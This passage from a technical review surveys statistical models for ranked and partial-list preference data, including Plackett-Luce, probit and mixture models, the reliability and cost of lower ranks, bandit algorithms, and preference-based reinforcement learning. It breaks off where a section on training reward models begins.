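Correlation in the noise matters only when it differs between pairs of items. If a judge adds the same amount to every score, the ranking doesn't change, so equal correlation between all pairs has the same effect as independent noise with a smaller variance.

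For any other pattern, the running sums no longer work, because fixing one item's score changes the distribution of the others. A top-l list requires l−1 comparisons between neighbours on the list and k−l comparisons between the last named item and the unnamed ones, for a total of k−1 whatever the value of l. Nair, Bhat and colleagues, in *On the use of probit based models for ranking data analysis*, therefore compute each list's probability as a (k−1)-dimensional normal integral. The integral has the same dimension for a full ranking as for a best-of-k choice, so a researcher who has already decided to model correlated noise saves little computation by asking for shorter lists.

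The statistical package Stata uses simulated integration for both kinds of data and offers the same options for the correlations. Cotton timed how long the standard simulator took to compute every item's probability of winning. With 1,000 random draws, it took 0.57 seconds for 200 items and 51 seconds for 1,000. Fitting single choices takes less computation than these timings suggest, because the likelihood of a judgement depends only on the probability of the item that won.

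The calculation is much faster if a few shared factors, such as a taste for brevity, explain the correlations. Once the analyst fixes the values of these factors, the remaining noise is independent, so the analyst can apply the one-dimensional method and then average over the possible values. With one shared factor, Cotton's program computed all the winning probabilities for 10,000 items in 0.18 seconds on a laptop and for a million items in 29 seconds. The same idea works for longer lists. An analyst who uses 20 values of the factor repeats the running sums 20 times.

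### Judges of several types

Judges may also disagree because they have different tastes. In a mixture model, each judge belongs to one of r types, and each type has its own Plackett-Luce utilities. The analyst doesn't know each judge's type and has to estimate the size of each type as well as its utilities. The probability of a list is the average of its probabilities under the r types, weighted by the sizes of the types. It takes only r times as long to calculate as a single Plackett-Luce probability, but the likelihood may have several peaks.

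Short lists can make it impossible to detect the different types of judge. Suppose half the judges give A, B, C and D the weights 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the other half give them 1, 2, 3 and 4. Each answer is then chosen as the best of the four a quarter of the time, just as if every judge were indifferent. Top-2 lists distinguish the two cases, because "A, B" has probability 1/9 and "A, D" 1/18, while indifferent judges would produce each with probability 1/12.

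A model is identifiable if different parameters always lead to different probabilities for the data. Without this property, even unlimited data may leave the analyst unable to choose between two explanations. Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, study how long the lists must be when judges choose from the whole collection. They prove that top-l lists alone can't identify every mixture of r types if

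l ≤ 2r − 2

Two types therefore need at least top-3 lists, and three types need at least top-5 lists. For two types and four or more items, the paper proves that top-3 lists are also sufficient. It leaves open whether any list length guarantees identification for three or more types.

Other kinds of data can replace the third rank. Zhao and Xia prove that each of the following also identifies two types when there are at least four items:

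- top-2 lists together with comparisons of every pair
- best-of-k choices from every set of two, three and four items
- full rankings of every set of four items

Best-of-k choices are enough, but pairwise comparisons alone and full rankings of three items are not. The best-of-k choices work because together they determine how often each ordered pair would take the top two places. B is the best of B, C and D either when it is the best of all four answers or when A comes first and B second. Subtracting B's probability of winning among all four from its probability of winning among B, C and D therefore gives the probability of the list "A, B". For a single type with weights 4, 3, 2 and 1, this is 3/6 − 3/10 = 1/5, as before. A researcher can thus obtain the second rank without asking any judge for it, but only by showing the same items in sets of different sizes.

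Zhao and Xia prove their negative results using mixtures in which every item except one has the same utility within each type, a pattern that real tastes are unlikely to fit exactly. Earlier work that they cite shows that full rankings of n items identify almost every mixture of up to ⌊(n−2)/2⌋! types, where the brackets mean rounding down. With ten items, that allows 24 types. But identifiability assumes unlimited data, and separating two almost indistinguishable mixtures may take an impractical number of judgements.

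For two types of judge, Zhao and Xia fit the parameters by matching the predicted frequencies of selected reports to the observed ones. On large datasets, this method was faster and more accurate than an existing algorithm that repeatedly estimates each judge's type and refits the utilities.

### The Mallows model

The Mallows model does not use utilities. It assumes one central ranking, and judges are less likely to report a ranking the further it is from the central one. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026) contrasts this model, in which a judge perceives a ranking directly, with models of noisy scores. In a model with normal noise, the judge perceives a score for each item and then sorts the scores.

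The effect of strong agreement between judges depends on the noise model. Khetan and Oh note that Mallows models are easier to learn when judges' rankings cluster tightly around the central one. In their Plackett-Luce simulations, a wider range of utilities, which also makes judges agree more, made the error much larger. They attribute the difference partly to the fact that Plackett-Luce estimation must recover the size of the gaps between items as well as their order.

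## Whether lower ranks can be trusted, and what they cost the judge

The gains from longer lists depend on the Plackett-Luce model's assumption that a judge's fifth pick follows the same rule as the first, with the same utilities and amount of noise. Judges who get tired or have no clear view about the less attractive items violate this assumption, and including their lower ranks can make the estimates worse. Economists and market researchers have tested the assumption since the early 1980s. Lower ranks often look less reliable, but part of the decline comes from the model rather than the judges.

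### Comparing early picks with late ones

In an early economic study of rankings, Beggs, Cardell and Hausman (1981) studied the demand for electric cars by asking households with more than one car to rank descriptions of hypothetical vehicles. According to *Willingness to Pay for Electric Vehicles and Their Attributes*, they found that electric cars would win only a small share of the market, that limited range was the main worry, and that tastes varied widely between households.

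In studies of this kind, an item's utility is usually a weighted sum of its attributes, such as price, and the analyst estimates the weights, or coefficients. If the model is right, first choices alone and full rankings should give about the same coefficients. Yan and Yoo (2014), in *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification*, trace the evidence against this back to Chapman and Staelin (1982). Many later studies have found that the coefficients change significantly as the analyst adds lower ranks.

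Chapman and Staelin's test fits the model twice, once with the same coefficients at every rank and once with separate coefficients for each rank. If judges follow the same rule at every rank, twice the gain in log-likelihood from the second fit has approximately a chi-square distribution, with one degree of freedom for each extra coefficient. An implausibly large gain under this distribution is a reason to cut the list at an earlier rank.

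Hausman and Ruud (1987), in *Specifying and testing econometric models for rank-ordered data*, let only the amount of noise change. Their model multiplies all utilities at rank j by a scale σ(j), with σ(1) = 1:

probability of picking item i at rank j = exp(σ(j) × u(i)) / (sum of exp(σ(j) × u(m)) over the items m still available)

A scale of 1 at every rank gives the Plackett-Luce model, and a scale of 0 means the judge picks at random. Hausman and Ruud observed that coefficients often shrink steadily towards zero as lower ranks enter the fit, as if the noise were growing. They concluded that judges take more care over their top choices. But the results depended on the products and on how many of them people ranked, so they gave no general rule for how many ranks to use.

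Later ranks can also differ from early ones without being noisier. In *Logit Models for Sets of Ranked Items*, Allison and Christakis (1994) analysed how 413 physicians ranked eight life-sustaining therapies by how likely they would be to withdraw them. A model with separate utilities for the first four ranks and the later ranks fitted much better than a model with a single set (chi-square of 74.3 on 7 degrees of freedom). The later utilities were almost as spread out as the early ones, with a standard deviation of 0.77 compared with 0.81, whereas careless ranking would have moved them closer together. A rise in the position of antibiotics among the later picks would explain most of the difference between the two sets of utilities.

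Allison and Christakis add that differences between judges can produce the same result. In the earlier example, two types of judge had opposite tastes. Their pooled first choices showed no apparent preference, but their second choices did show one, even though each judge followed the Plackett-Luce rule at every rank.

### A judge who guesses second place

Suppose items A, B and C have weights 4, 2 and 1. Each judge picks the best item by the Plackett-Luce rule, then flips a coin to decide which of the other two comes second. As the number of judges grows, the first choices approach the ratio 4 to 2 to 1, so a fit that uses only first choices recovers the correct weights.

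A fit to the full rankings has to explain the coin flips with the same weights. As before, each item's predicted number of picks must equal the observed number. C comes first in 1/7 of rankings and wins the coin flip in half of the other 6/7, so its equation is

w(C)/(w(A) + w(B) + w(C)) + 4/7 × w(C)/(w(B) + w(C)) + 2/7 × w(C)/(w(A) + w(C)) = 1/7 + 3/7

Solving this together with the equation for A gives weights in the ratio 2.20 to 1.23 to 1. The utility gap between A and B shrinks from 0.69 to 0.59, and the gap between B and C from 0.69 to 0.20. The lower gap shrinks more because most of the evidence about it comes from the coin flips.

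The full rankings still have a smaller variance, so they can be more accurate in a small study. The table gives the approximate expected squared error for N judgements, summed over the three utilities.

| Method | Careful judges | Second choice a coin flip |
|---|---|---|
| First choices only | 8.2/N | 8.2/N |
| Full rankings | 4.1/N | 4.0/N + 0.20 |
| Full rankings, with a scale for the second rank | 6.3/N | 8.2/N |

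The 0.20 is the squared bias, which doesn't shrink as N grows. Full rankings have the smaller error as long as

N < (variance term for first choices − variance term for full rankings) / squared bias

Here the limit is about 21 judgements. This figure is rough because the variances come from large-sample theory, and in about 4% of studies of that size nobody would put C first. If the judges guessed only one second choice in ten, the limit would rise to about 1,600 judgements. The bias is roughly proportional to the share of guesses, so halving that share roughly quadruples the limit.

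An analyst who waits for a significant test result before dropping the lower ranks will often keep using them after they have begun to increase the error. Hausman's specification test compares an estimate from first choices with one from full rankings. If judges are careful, the variance of the difference between the two estimates equals the difference between their variances. For a single utility gap, the limit on N is therefore reached roughly when the expected difference equals one standard error. A significant result usually requires a difference of about two standard errors, which takes roughly four times as many judgements.

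The last row of the table shows how estimating a scale for the second rank affects accuracy. If the second choices are random, the scale goes to zero and the fit is as accurate as one from first choices alone. If the judges are careful, the analyst keeps slightly less than half of the gain from the second rank, because the second choices are now used to estimate the scale as well as the utilities.

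### Carelessness or the wrong noise

Yan and Yoo argue that coefficients can shrink even when judges are careful. In their simulations, judges rank the items by utility plus noise without mistakes, but the noise isn't always Gumbel.

In one example, three items have utilities of 2.22, 1.11 and 0, and the noise is normal. With unlimited data, first choices give estimates of 2.33 and 1.30 for the top two items, relative to the third, while full rankings give 1.97 and 0.95. Chapman and Staelin's test rejected the hypothesis that utilities are the same across ranks in 20% of simulated samples of 100 judges and 78% of samples of 500. With Gumbel noise, it rejected the hypothesis in about 5% of samples, as it should. Under normal noise, the estimated scale for the second rank averaged about 0.67, although the judges were just as reliable at both ranks. In a similar simulation with five items, the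 average scales for the second, third and fourth ranks were 0.82, 0.71 and 0.63, a pattern that could be mistaken for growing fatigue.

Normal noise has this effect because a favourite that fails to come first has probably had a poor draw. When the second item came first in the three-item example, the favourite took second place 83% of the time, compared with the 91% predicted by the Plackett-Luce model fitted to first choices. Under Gumbel noise, failing to come first does not affect an item's chance in the next pick.

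To find out how much of the decline is real, Nair and colleagues fitted models with both kinds of noise to two surveys. In the first, 91 Dutch students ranked six gaming platforms. At the 10% level, the Plackett-Luce scales were significantly below 1 at three ranks, but none of the scales under normal noise was. With so few students, this is weak evidence that they ranked consistently. In the second survey, minibus operators in Hong Kong gave 903 rankings of four hypothetical buses. The scales under normal noise were closer to 1 than the Plackett-Luce scales but still significantly below it, so some of the decline in this survey seems to be real.

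Assuming normal noise can also bias the coefficients. When Nair and colleagues simulated Gumbel noise and fitted the normal model, the coefficients grew as they added lower ranks. If real noise is close to Gumbel, this growth could hide a decline in the judge's care at lower ranks.

A different comparison avoids the choice between noise distributions. *A framework for analyzing rank ordered data with application to automobile demand* shows that, in a random utility model with three items, first-choice probabilities determine the probability of every ranking. The subtraction used earlier for judges of several types gives

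P(A first, B second) = P(B beats C) − P(B is the best of A, B and C)

A researcher could ask some judges for pairwise comparisons and others for rankings of three, then check whether the two sides of the equation agree. They should agree for Yan and Yoo's judges, whatever the noise. If the coin-flipping judges compare pairs carefully, the right-hand side is 2/3 − 2/7, or 0.38, but the share of their rankings with A first and B second is only 0.29. The check assumes that people apply the same utilities to pairs as to sets of three.

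### Using doubtful ranks

Allison and Christakis recommend dropping the later ranks if the test suggests that their quality has declined. If the ranks differ without becoming noisier, as in their own data, they consider it fairly safe to keep the whole list, because cutting it can greatly reduce precision.

Cutting every list at the same rank also discards good data from judges who could have ranked further. Van Dijk, Fok and Paap (2007) allow for judges who differ in their ability to rank. Some can rank every item, while others can rank only the first few and order the rest at random. If q(j) is the share of judges who can rank exactly j of the k items, with a full ranker counted under j = k−1, then

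P(ranking) = sum over j from 0 to k−1 of q(j) × P(the first j items as a top-j list) / (k−j)!

The coin-flipping judges all have j = 1. The analyst estimates the shares together with the utilities, without having to decide which judges were guessing. Hausman and Ruud's scales instead apply the same amount of noise to every judge at a given rank.

Neither approach helps if later picks follow a different rule instead of a noisier version of the same one. *Rank-heterogeneous preference models for school choice* (Awadelkarim, Seshadri and colleagues, 2023) studied lists of kindergarten programmes that families submitted to the San Francisco school district. The models were fitted to the lists of 5,115 households for 2017–18, which averaged about ten programmes, and tested on the following year's lists.

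Their main model relaxes Luce's axiom by letting each pick depend on the earlier ones:

score of item i = u(i) + average of c(i, m) over the items m already on the list

Here c(i, m) is positive if listing m makes the family more likely to list i. With 154 programmes there are 23,562 such numbers, so Awadelkarim and colleagues calculate them from two short vectors for each programme. The list is empty at the first pick, and the model predicts that pick about as well as Plackett-Luce does. It predicts lower ranks much better than Plackett-Luce, even if it uses only the family's first choice. For example, once a family has listed one special education programme, it becomes much more likely to list another.

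These lower ranks contain information about what each family wants, which a noise scale or a shorter list would waste. Awadelkarim and colleagues also fitted separate utilities at each rank, while pulling those of neighbouring ranks towards each other. This improved predictions of first choices but made little difference further down, probably because fewer families rank that many programmes. First choices may need their own utilities because many families have priority at one school, often one an older sibling attends, and most of these families rank it first.

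The dependence on earlier picks is still a problem for an analyst who wants a single utility for each item. Special education programmes listed after another such programme are ranked there partly because of the family's needs, so a plain Plackett-Luce fit would overstate their general appeal.

### How long the extra ranks take

In *A Cost-Effective Framework for Preference Elicitation and Aggregation* (2018), Zhao, Li and colleagues timed 408 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The workers ranked New York hotels by dragging them into order. Each hotel's description gave its guest rating, its price and the travel times to Times Square and the nearest airport.

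In the first experiment, workers ranked sets of two to ten hotels in full, and the average time was about 5.33 seconds per hotel. In the second, they saw ten hotels and ranked the best l, which took

32.25 + 1.38 × l seconds

So reading and comparing ten hotels took about half a minute, and each extra rank took less than a second and a half. The table combines these times with the information formula for items of equal utility, assuming that judges take equal care at every rank.

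| Report | Seconds | Information | Information per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | 10.7 | 0.50 | 2.8 |
| Full ranking of four | 21.3 | 1.92 | 5.4 |
| Best-of-10 choice | 33.6 | 0.90 | 1.6 |
| Top-3 list of ten | 36.4 | 2.66 | 4.4 |
| Top-5 list of ten | 39.2 | 4.35 | 6.7 |
| Top-9 list of ten | 44.7 | 7.07 | 9.5 |
| Full ranking of ten | 53.3 | 7.07 | 8.0 |

The last two rows show the same amount of information, but their times differ because they come from separate experiments with different workers and hotels. With either time, a full ranking of ten gives about three times as much information per minute as pairwise comparisons, and best-of-10 choices give the least.

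This advantage could survive a lot of careless ranking. A worker could make five pairwise comparisons, with total information of 2.5, in the 53 seconds it takes to rank ten items in full. The first three places in the ranking provide 2.66. Even if the worker guessed every place below third, the ranking would still be as informative as the pairs, provided the analyst cut the list after third place.

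At the study's average pay of $3.16 an hour, a pairwise comparison cost about 0.9 cents and a full ranking of ten hotels about 4.7 cents. The ratio between these costs matters more than the amounts, but it may not hold for other material. Each hotel was described by four facts that fit on one line, so a worker could see all ten at once. Someone ranking ten essays has to remember them or reread them, which could make each extra rank much slower.

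Zhao and colleagues did not measure whether workers agreed with each other or would have given the same ranking twice. Caparrós and colleagues (2008) found that the first choices in a ranking task led to similar results to those from a task that asked only for a first choice. Asking for more ranks therefore didn't seem to distort the first one, so a researcher could collect a full ranking and decide later how much of it to use.

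Agreement between judges would be a weak test of the lower ranks. If A, B and C have weights of 4, 2 and 1, two careful judges agree on whether B or C is better 56% of the time (5/9), while two judges who guess agree 50% of the time. Detecting this difference at two standard errors would take more than 300 pairs of judges. Low agreement near the bottom of a ranking may therefore reflect items that are close in utility rather than careless judging.

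### When judges choose the length

In elections and school admissions, people usually decide how many options to rank. *Statistical Models of Top-k Partial Orders* studies five San Francisco elections and two years of the city's kindergarten applications. In the 2019 mayoral election, 178,924 voters ranked an average of 2.6 of the seven options. For 2018–19, 3,544 households ranked an average of ten of 152 kindergarten programmes, although the most common list length was one.

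The paper describes two ways to model the length. A judge could first settle on a length l and then produce a list of that length:

P(list) = P(l) × P(the named items in order, given l)

If tastes don't depend on l, the first factor doesn't involve the utilities and the second is the usual Plackett-Luce probability, so an analyst can ignore the choice of length without affecting the estimates.

Alternatively, the judge could decide at each pick whether to stop. The paper treats stopping as an extra option with its own weight e, so the probability of picking item i from items of total weight W is

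w(i)/(W + e) = W/(W + e) × w(i)/W

The first fraction is the probability of continuing, and the second is the ordinary Plackett-Luce probability of the next pick. Fitting only the second fractions still gives consistent estimates, but it discards any information about the utilities in the stopping decisions. The same holds for any stopping rule that depends only on the items already named. This condition is weaker than Han and Xu's assumption that list length is unrelated to the utilities.

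The estimates are biased if people who stop early have different tastes from those who rank more candidates. Suppose half the voters give candidates A, B and C the weights 4, 2 and 1 and name only their favourite, while the other half give them the weights 1, 2 and 4 and rank all three. A and C are equally popular overall, but a single Plackett-Luce model fitted to all the ballots gives C about 1.4 times the weight of A, because only the second group provides second choices.

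On the paper's kindergarten data, models that let tastes depend on list length predicted new lists about as well as models that didn't, so ignoring the choice of length may do little harm there. On the election data, the best model let the weights of the candidates and of stopping change at every pick. Models with a single fixed weight for stopping predicted worst on both kinds of data, so people don't seem to treat stopping as just another candidate.

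Families may also submit short lists for reasons other than indifference. The paper notes that they may stop because finding out about schools takes effort, because they misunderstand the admissions system or because they are too confident of getting a place. About 11% of households in San Francisco get none of the programmes they list. The Plackett-Luce likelihood treats a family as preferring every listed programme to every unlisted one, including those it had never heard of. The estimated utility of a little-known programme therefore depends on how many families know about it as well as how much they like it.

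If the researcher instead sets l in advance, some judges have to rank more items than they would have chosen to, and they may guess the last few places.

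## When the learner chooses the questions

The results so far assume that the researcher decides in advance which sets of items to show. A learning algorithm can instead choose each set based on the earlier answers. It can drop items that have clearly lost and use the remaining judgements to compare those that are closely matched.

Researchers usually set such a learner one of two goals. The first is to find a near-best item with as few judgements as possible. Given a tolerance ε and an error rate δ, the learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, return an item that beats the true best item more than 1/2 − ε of the time. If ε = 0.1, any item that beats the best one more than 40% of the time is acceptable.

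The second goal is to keep cumulative regret low. Regret is the total value lost compared with offering the best item from the start, so every poor item the learner shows adds to it. A drinks company would face this problem if it had to sell its experimental flavours while finding out which ones people like.

### Larger sets or longer lists

If judges name only the winner, showing more items hardly helps in the worst case. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* proves that finding a near-best item takes on the order of (n/ε²) × ln(1/δ) judgements, whatever the set size. With top-l lists, the lower bound falls to

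(n/(l × ε²)) × ln(1/δ)

and the paper's algorithms reach it up to a logarithmic factor. Saha and Gopalan also found no faster rate from larger sets when the learner has to rank the whole collection from winners alone.

The proof of the lower bound uses a collection that is hard to search. One item has weight R = (1/2 + ε)/(1/2 − ε) and all the others have weight 1, so the best item beats each of the others with probability 1/2 + ε. A second case changes only the weight of one other item, a, to R², which makes a the best. A reliable learner must give different answers in the two cases, but it can distinguish them only through judgements that include a.

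The evidence that a judgement gives against the alternative is the average log-ratio of its probabilities in the two worlds. A best-of-k choice that includes a gives at most (k−1)/k² × (R − 1/R)². The learner has to rule out n − 1 such alternatives, and one judgement provides evidence about every item in the set. Adding this up over the k items gives at most

(1 − 1/k) × (R − 1/R)²

The first factor is the information in one pick when utilities are equal, taken from the formula for fixed questions. Saha and Gopalan round it up to 1, which removes k from their result. "No gain from larger sets" can therefore still include a gain of up to a factor of two, the maximum under that formula.

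The evidence from successive picks in a top-l list adds up. If we keep the exact factors, 1 − 1/k becomes l − (H_k − H_(k−l)), which is the information in the whole list. This lies between l/2 and l, so the proof gives the l-fold gain only approximately.

One of the paper's algorithms, Trace-the-Best, shows how a learner can achieve these rates. It keeps a current champion and shows it with k − 1 challengers for

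(2k/(l × ε²)) × ln(2n/δ)

judgements, splitting each answer into pairs. If the leading challenger beats the champion in more than 1/2 + ε/2 of their pairs, it becomes the new champion. The learner then discards the other items and brings in k − 1 new challengers. Splitting remains safe even though the sets depend on earlier answers, because under the Plackett-Luce model the odds between two items are the same in every set.

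Larger sets reduce the number of rounds to about n/(k−1). But a judgement that reveals only the winner compares the champion with the leading challenger only if one of them wins. This is guaranteed in just 1/k of judgements, so each round needs k times as many, which cancels nearly all of the gain from having fewer rounds. With top-l lists, the guaranteed share rises to l/k.

The table shows both calculations for 1,000 items with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The minimum uses the exact information factors, without rounding them up.

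| Report | Information | Minimum judgements in the hard case | Judgements used by Trace-the-Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | 0.50 | 6,100 | 4,230,000 |
| Best-of-10 choice | 0.90 | 3,400 | 2,350,000 |
| Top-5 list of ten | 4.35 | 700 | 470,000 |
| Full ranking of ten | 7.07 | 430 | 260,000 |

The last two columns differ by a factor of 600 to 700, so neither is much use for planning a study. But their values fall by nearly the same proportions, and both depend far more on list length than on set size.

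### Easier collections

The hard case has n − 1 runners-up, all equally close to the best item. In most collections, many items are much worse than that, and a learner can drop them early. Saha and Gopalan (2019), in *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model*, scale the weights so that the best item has weight 1 and write Δ(i) for the amount by which item i falls short. Apart from logarithmic factors, their algorithm finds the best item from winners alone in about

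(W_k/k) × (sum over the other items of 1/Δ(i)²)

judgements, where W_k is the total weight of the k heaviest items. Top-l lists again divide the number by about l.

If one rival out of 999 falls short by 0.1 and the rest by 0.5, the sum is about 4,100, compared with 99,900 if all fell short by 0.1. A researcher who must spread the judgements evenly in advance has to test every item as thoroughly as the closest rival.

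The factor W_k/k also qualifies the claim that larger sets don't help. It is close to 1 when the top items are nearly equal, but in a set of ten where one item has weight 1 and the rest have 0.01, it is only about 0.11. The favourite then wins 92% of best-of-10 choices, and each win is evidence against nine rivals at once. Large sets with only the winner revealed can therefore work well for finding a clear favourite, though they give little information about the other items' utilities.

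### Keeping regret low

List length has the same effect on regret. In Saha and Gopalan (2019), in *Combinatorial Bandits with Relative Feedback*, the learner may show up to k items at a time, and its regret for each judgement is the average gap in weight between the best item and the items shown. The only way to avoid regret is to show the best item alone, but this produces no new information. The learner must therefore keep testing rivals occasionally, and its regret grows with the logarithm of the number of judgements:

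regret ≈ constant × (n/l) × ln N

The constant depends on how close the second-best item is to the best. Saha and Gopalan prove that their algorithm, MaxMin-UCB, achieves this order, and that no consistently good learner can improve on it in general.

MaxMin-UCB estimates how often each item beats each other item and adds a margin for uncertainty, so that items with few comparisons can still be chosen. It never shows more than l + 1 items, even if k is larger. If the judge picks only a winner, it shows two items, and if the judge lists the top three, it shows four, so each answer gives a full ranking of the items shown. This minimizes how much the judge has to read, but a top-3 list from a larger set would carry more information.

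A second version of the problem requires the learner to show exactly k items and obtain a full ranking each time. It aims to show the k best items, as a shop with k places on a shelf might. The lowest achievable regret is then of order

(n − k) × ln N / (k × Δ)

where Δ is the gap in weight between the k-th and (k+1)-th best items. Here k appears in the denominator because the list grows with the set.

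### Planning questions from the items' features

The learners above treat each item as unrelated to the others. If items have known features, such as a language model's numerical representation of a text, one judgement can also improve predictions about items the judge hasn't seen. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues, 2024) assumes that an item's utility is a weighted sum of d features. Its method uses only these features to choose which sets of k items judges should rank in full, so all the sets can be chosen before judging starts.

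Write x(i) for the features of item i and π(S) for the share of judgements devoted to set S. The plan's information is summarised by the matrix

V = sum over sets S of π(S) × sum over pairs i, j in S of (x(i) − x(j))(x(i) − x(j))ᵀ

A D-optimal design chooses the shares that maximise the determinant of V. A larger determinant means a smaller region of plausible feature weights. If length were the only feature, the best set of four texts would contain the two longest and the two shortest, because this maximises the sum of squared differences in length.

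The criterion treats the pairs in a ranking as independent, which overstates the information. But when all utilities are equal, the true information in any top-l list is proportional to the same sum over pairs, with a multiplier that depends only on k and l, so the same plan is best for every list length. With unequal utilities, this is only approximately true.

Such a design is hard to compute because there are so many possible sets. A hundred items form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three, but about 17 trillion sets of ten. The Frank-Wolfe method, a standard way to find the design, starts with any design and repeatedly moves some of the judgements to the set that would raise the criterion fastest. To find that set, it has to score every possible set at every step.

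Thekumparampil and colleagues' algorithm, DopeWolfe, scores only a random sample of the sets at each step, such as 100,000 of the 17 trillion. It first calculates how uncertain the utility gap between each pair of items would be under the current plan. A set's score is the sum of these values over its pairs, so scoring a set of ten items means adding 45 numbers. DopeWolfe also updates the inverse of V after each step instead of recalculating it from scratch.

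Sampling reduces the computation per step but could require many more steps. The proven upper limit on the number of steps grows with the ratio of possible sets to sampled sets, which is over 170 million in this example. The proof assumes that a step makes no progress unless the sample includes the best set. In practice, a good set is nearly as useful, and Thekumparampil and colleagues saw no such slowdown. With sets of three from 100 items, 1,000 steps took 27 minutes on a large server, and about 100 steps were usually enough.

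They tested the plans on three collections of questions with candidate answers. In simulations with 100 to 1,000 judgements, DopeWolfe's plans left fewer pairs of answers in the wrong order than random sets or sets chosen by clustering. Rankings of three gave better results than pairs for the same number of judgements. On two of the collections, they also took judgements from existing rankings of 100 answers per question, using sets of up to ten. DopeWolfe again did better than random sets, and both improved as the sets grew. But these judgements were copied from one fixed ranking without noise, which made the lower ranks as reliable as the first, so the experiments measure the benefit of longer rankings under ideal conditions.

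### Longer rankings in preference-based reinforcement learning

Thekumparampil and colleagues' theory did not predict the improvement they observed. Their upper bound on the prediction error increases with k, even though a longer ranking contains more information. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, found the same problem in two other analyses and proved a bound that decreases as k grows.

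Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a system from comparisons between its actions instead of numerical rewards. In Lee and colleagues' version, prompts arrive at random from a fixed distribution. For each prompt, the learner selects up to k of n answers and a judge ranks the selected answers. After N rankings, the learner chooses one answer for every prompt, and its error is the average reward it loses by not choosing the best one. The theory assumes that judges follow the Plackett-Luce model and that rewards are a weighted sum of d known features, with both features and weights bounded in size.

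If every set contains k answers, the main term in their bound on the error is

d/√(k × N)

apart from logarithms and constants. Doubling the length of the rankings is then worth as much as doubling the number of judgements.

Thekumparampil and colleagues' proof shows part of the reason that earlier bounds did not reflect this gain. The proof adds up the information from all the pairs in a ranking and then divides by k(k−1), a step taken from earlier work. If each item has its own feature, a ranking of any length then counts as no more informative than a single pairwise comparison. Other steps in the proof make the bound grow with k.

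Lee and colleagues instead count the information in each pick. Their algorithm, M-AUPO, starts with the pair of answers whose difference in reward is most uncertain, and adds more as long as the average uncertainty per answer doesn't fall. A set of k answers therefore resolves about k times the average uncertainty per answer. Since the total uncertainty about d feature weights is limited, larger sets resolve it faster.

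They also prove that no method can have an error below the order of d/(k√N) in general. This leaves a gap of √k between the two bounds, although the paper describes them as matching for full-sized sets. The upper bound probably has the right rate, because error normally shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the information. When features have limited size, each pick carries at most one unit of information, so a ranking of k answers carries at most k − 1 units.

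Because judges always rank the whole set, the result doesn't separate the effect of list length from that of set size. Saha and Gopalan's results suggest that most of the gain comes from the extra ranks.

#### Full likelihood or pairs

Lee and colleagues analyse two ways to use each ranking: the full Plackett-Luce likelihood and a split into all its pairs. The error bounds for both have the same main term. Each bound also has a second term, which shrinks faster than the main term as N grows and is smaller by a factor of k⁴ when the learner uses pairs.

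The second terms are so large that the bounds are of little use in small studies. With five features, rankings of five answers and feature weights of length at most 1, the second term exceeds the main one until N reaches about 20 million for pairs and 8 trillion for the full likelihood, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The comparison of computing time is also mixed. Updating the estimates takes on the order of k²d³ steps per judgement with the full likelihood and k³d³ with pairs, since there are more pairs than picks. Choosing the next set is harder with the full likelihood, because the learner has to average over the rankings the judge might give, whereas with pairs it can calculate the uncertainty exactly. Lee and colleagues conclude that pairs are more efficient overall, but this depends on how many rankings the learner has to sample for that average.

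The first experiment used 100 simulated prompts, 100 possible answers and five features. With both methods, the error fell as k rose from 2 to 10. The results after 200 judgements with k = 5 were as follows:

| Method of choosing answers | Error with full likelihood | Error with pairs |
|---|---|---|
| M-AUPO | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Random sets | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Current best answer and a random one | 0.14 | 0.13 |
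| DopeWolfe | 0.17 | 0.16 |

Lee and colleagues attribute the advantage of pairs to approximation errors that the full likelihood introduces when the learner chooses a set. So the result doesn't contradict the earlier finding that splitting loses some accuracy when both methods use the same rankings. DopeWolfe did badly because it plans for each prompt separately and can't use what it learns from one prompt on another.

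The second experiment used 5,000 real prompts from each of two datasets, with 2,048 features computed by a language model. A reward model made the judgements. The error again fell as k increased from 2 to 7. With k = 3, M-AUPO's error after 20,000 judgements was about a quarter lower than with random sets on one dataset and a fifth lower on the other. As in the earlier experiments, no person had to read as many as seven answers, so the results don't account for fatigue or carelessness in the lower ranks.

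### What longer lists cannot reveal

A longer list improves the estimates of utility differences, but some decisions depend on more than those differences. Cao, Shi and Shroff (2026), in *Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries*, consider users who volunteer their priorities, for example by asking for a "cheap and clean hotel". They treat each request as a top-l list of objectives, whose length can vary. The error in the estimated priorities shrinks in proportion to

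√(log N / (average l × N))

so the total number of priorities named determines the accuracy, as in the results for fixed questions.

But a learner can't tell from the lists how much weight a user puts on all the objectives together. Suppose one user gives cheapness a weight of 1 and cleanliness 0, while another gives them 2 and 1. Both users produce any given list with the same probability. Now suppose one hotel scores 1 for cheapness and 0 for cleanliness, and a second scores 0.6 and 0.9. The first user prefers the first hotel by 1 to 0.6, and the second user prefers the second hotel by 2.1 to 2. Cao and colleagues prove that a learner relying only on such lists can have regret that grows in proportion to N, however long the lists are. Their algorithm also uses numerical ratings of the options that users try.

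Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning and Equilibrium Computation with Ranking Feedback*, allow utilities to change arbitrarily between judgements. They prove that if judges rank the options by their current utilities with little enough noise, regret can grow in proportion to N. This can happen even with only two options, when the list cannot be made any longer.

An option that is slightly better on most days and much worse on the others will win most comparisons, even if its average utility is lower. The rankings record how often it wins but not how much it loses by. Liu and colleagues' algorithms avoid this growth in regret when the total change in utilities is small enough, or when judges rank all the options by their average utility so far and the rankings are noisy enough.

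## Training reward models on rankings

Most of the methods described so far estimate a separate utility for every item. A reward model instead computes the utility from the item's content, so it can score items that no judge has seen. For a language model, the item is an answer y to a prompt x. A neural network with parameters θ maps x and y to a score r(x, y), which replaces u(i) in the Plackett-Luce probability.

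### One run of the network per answer

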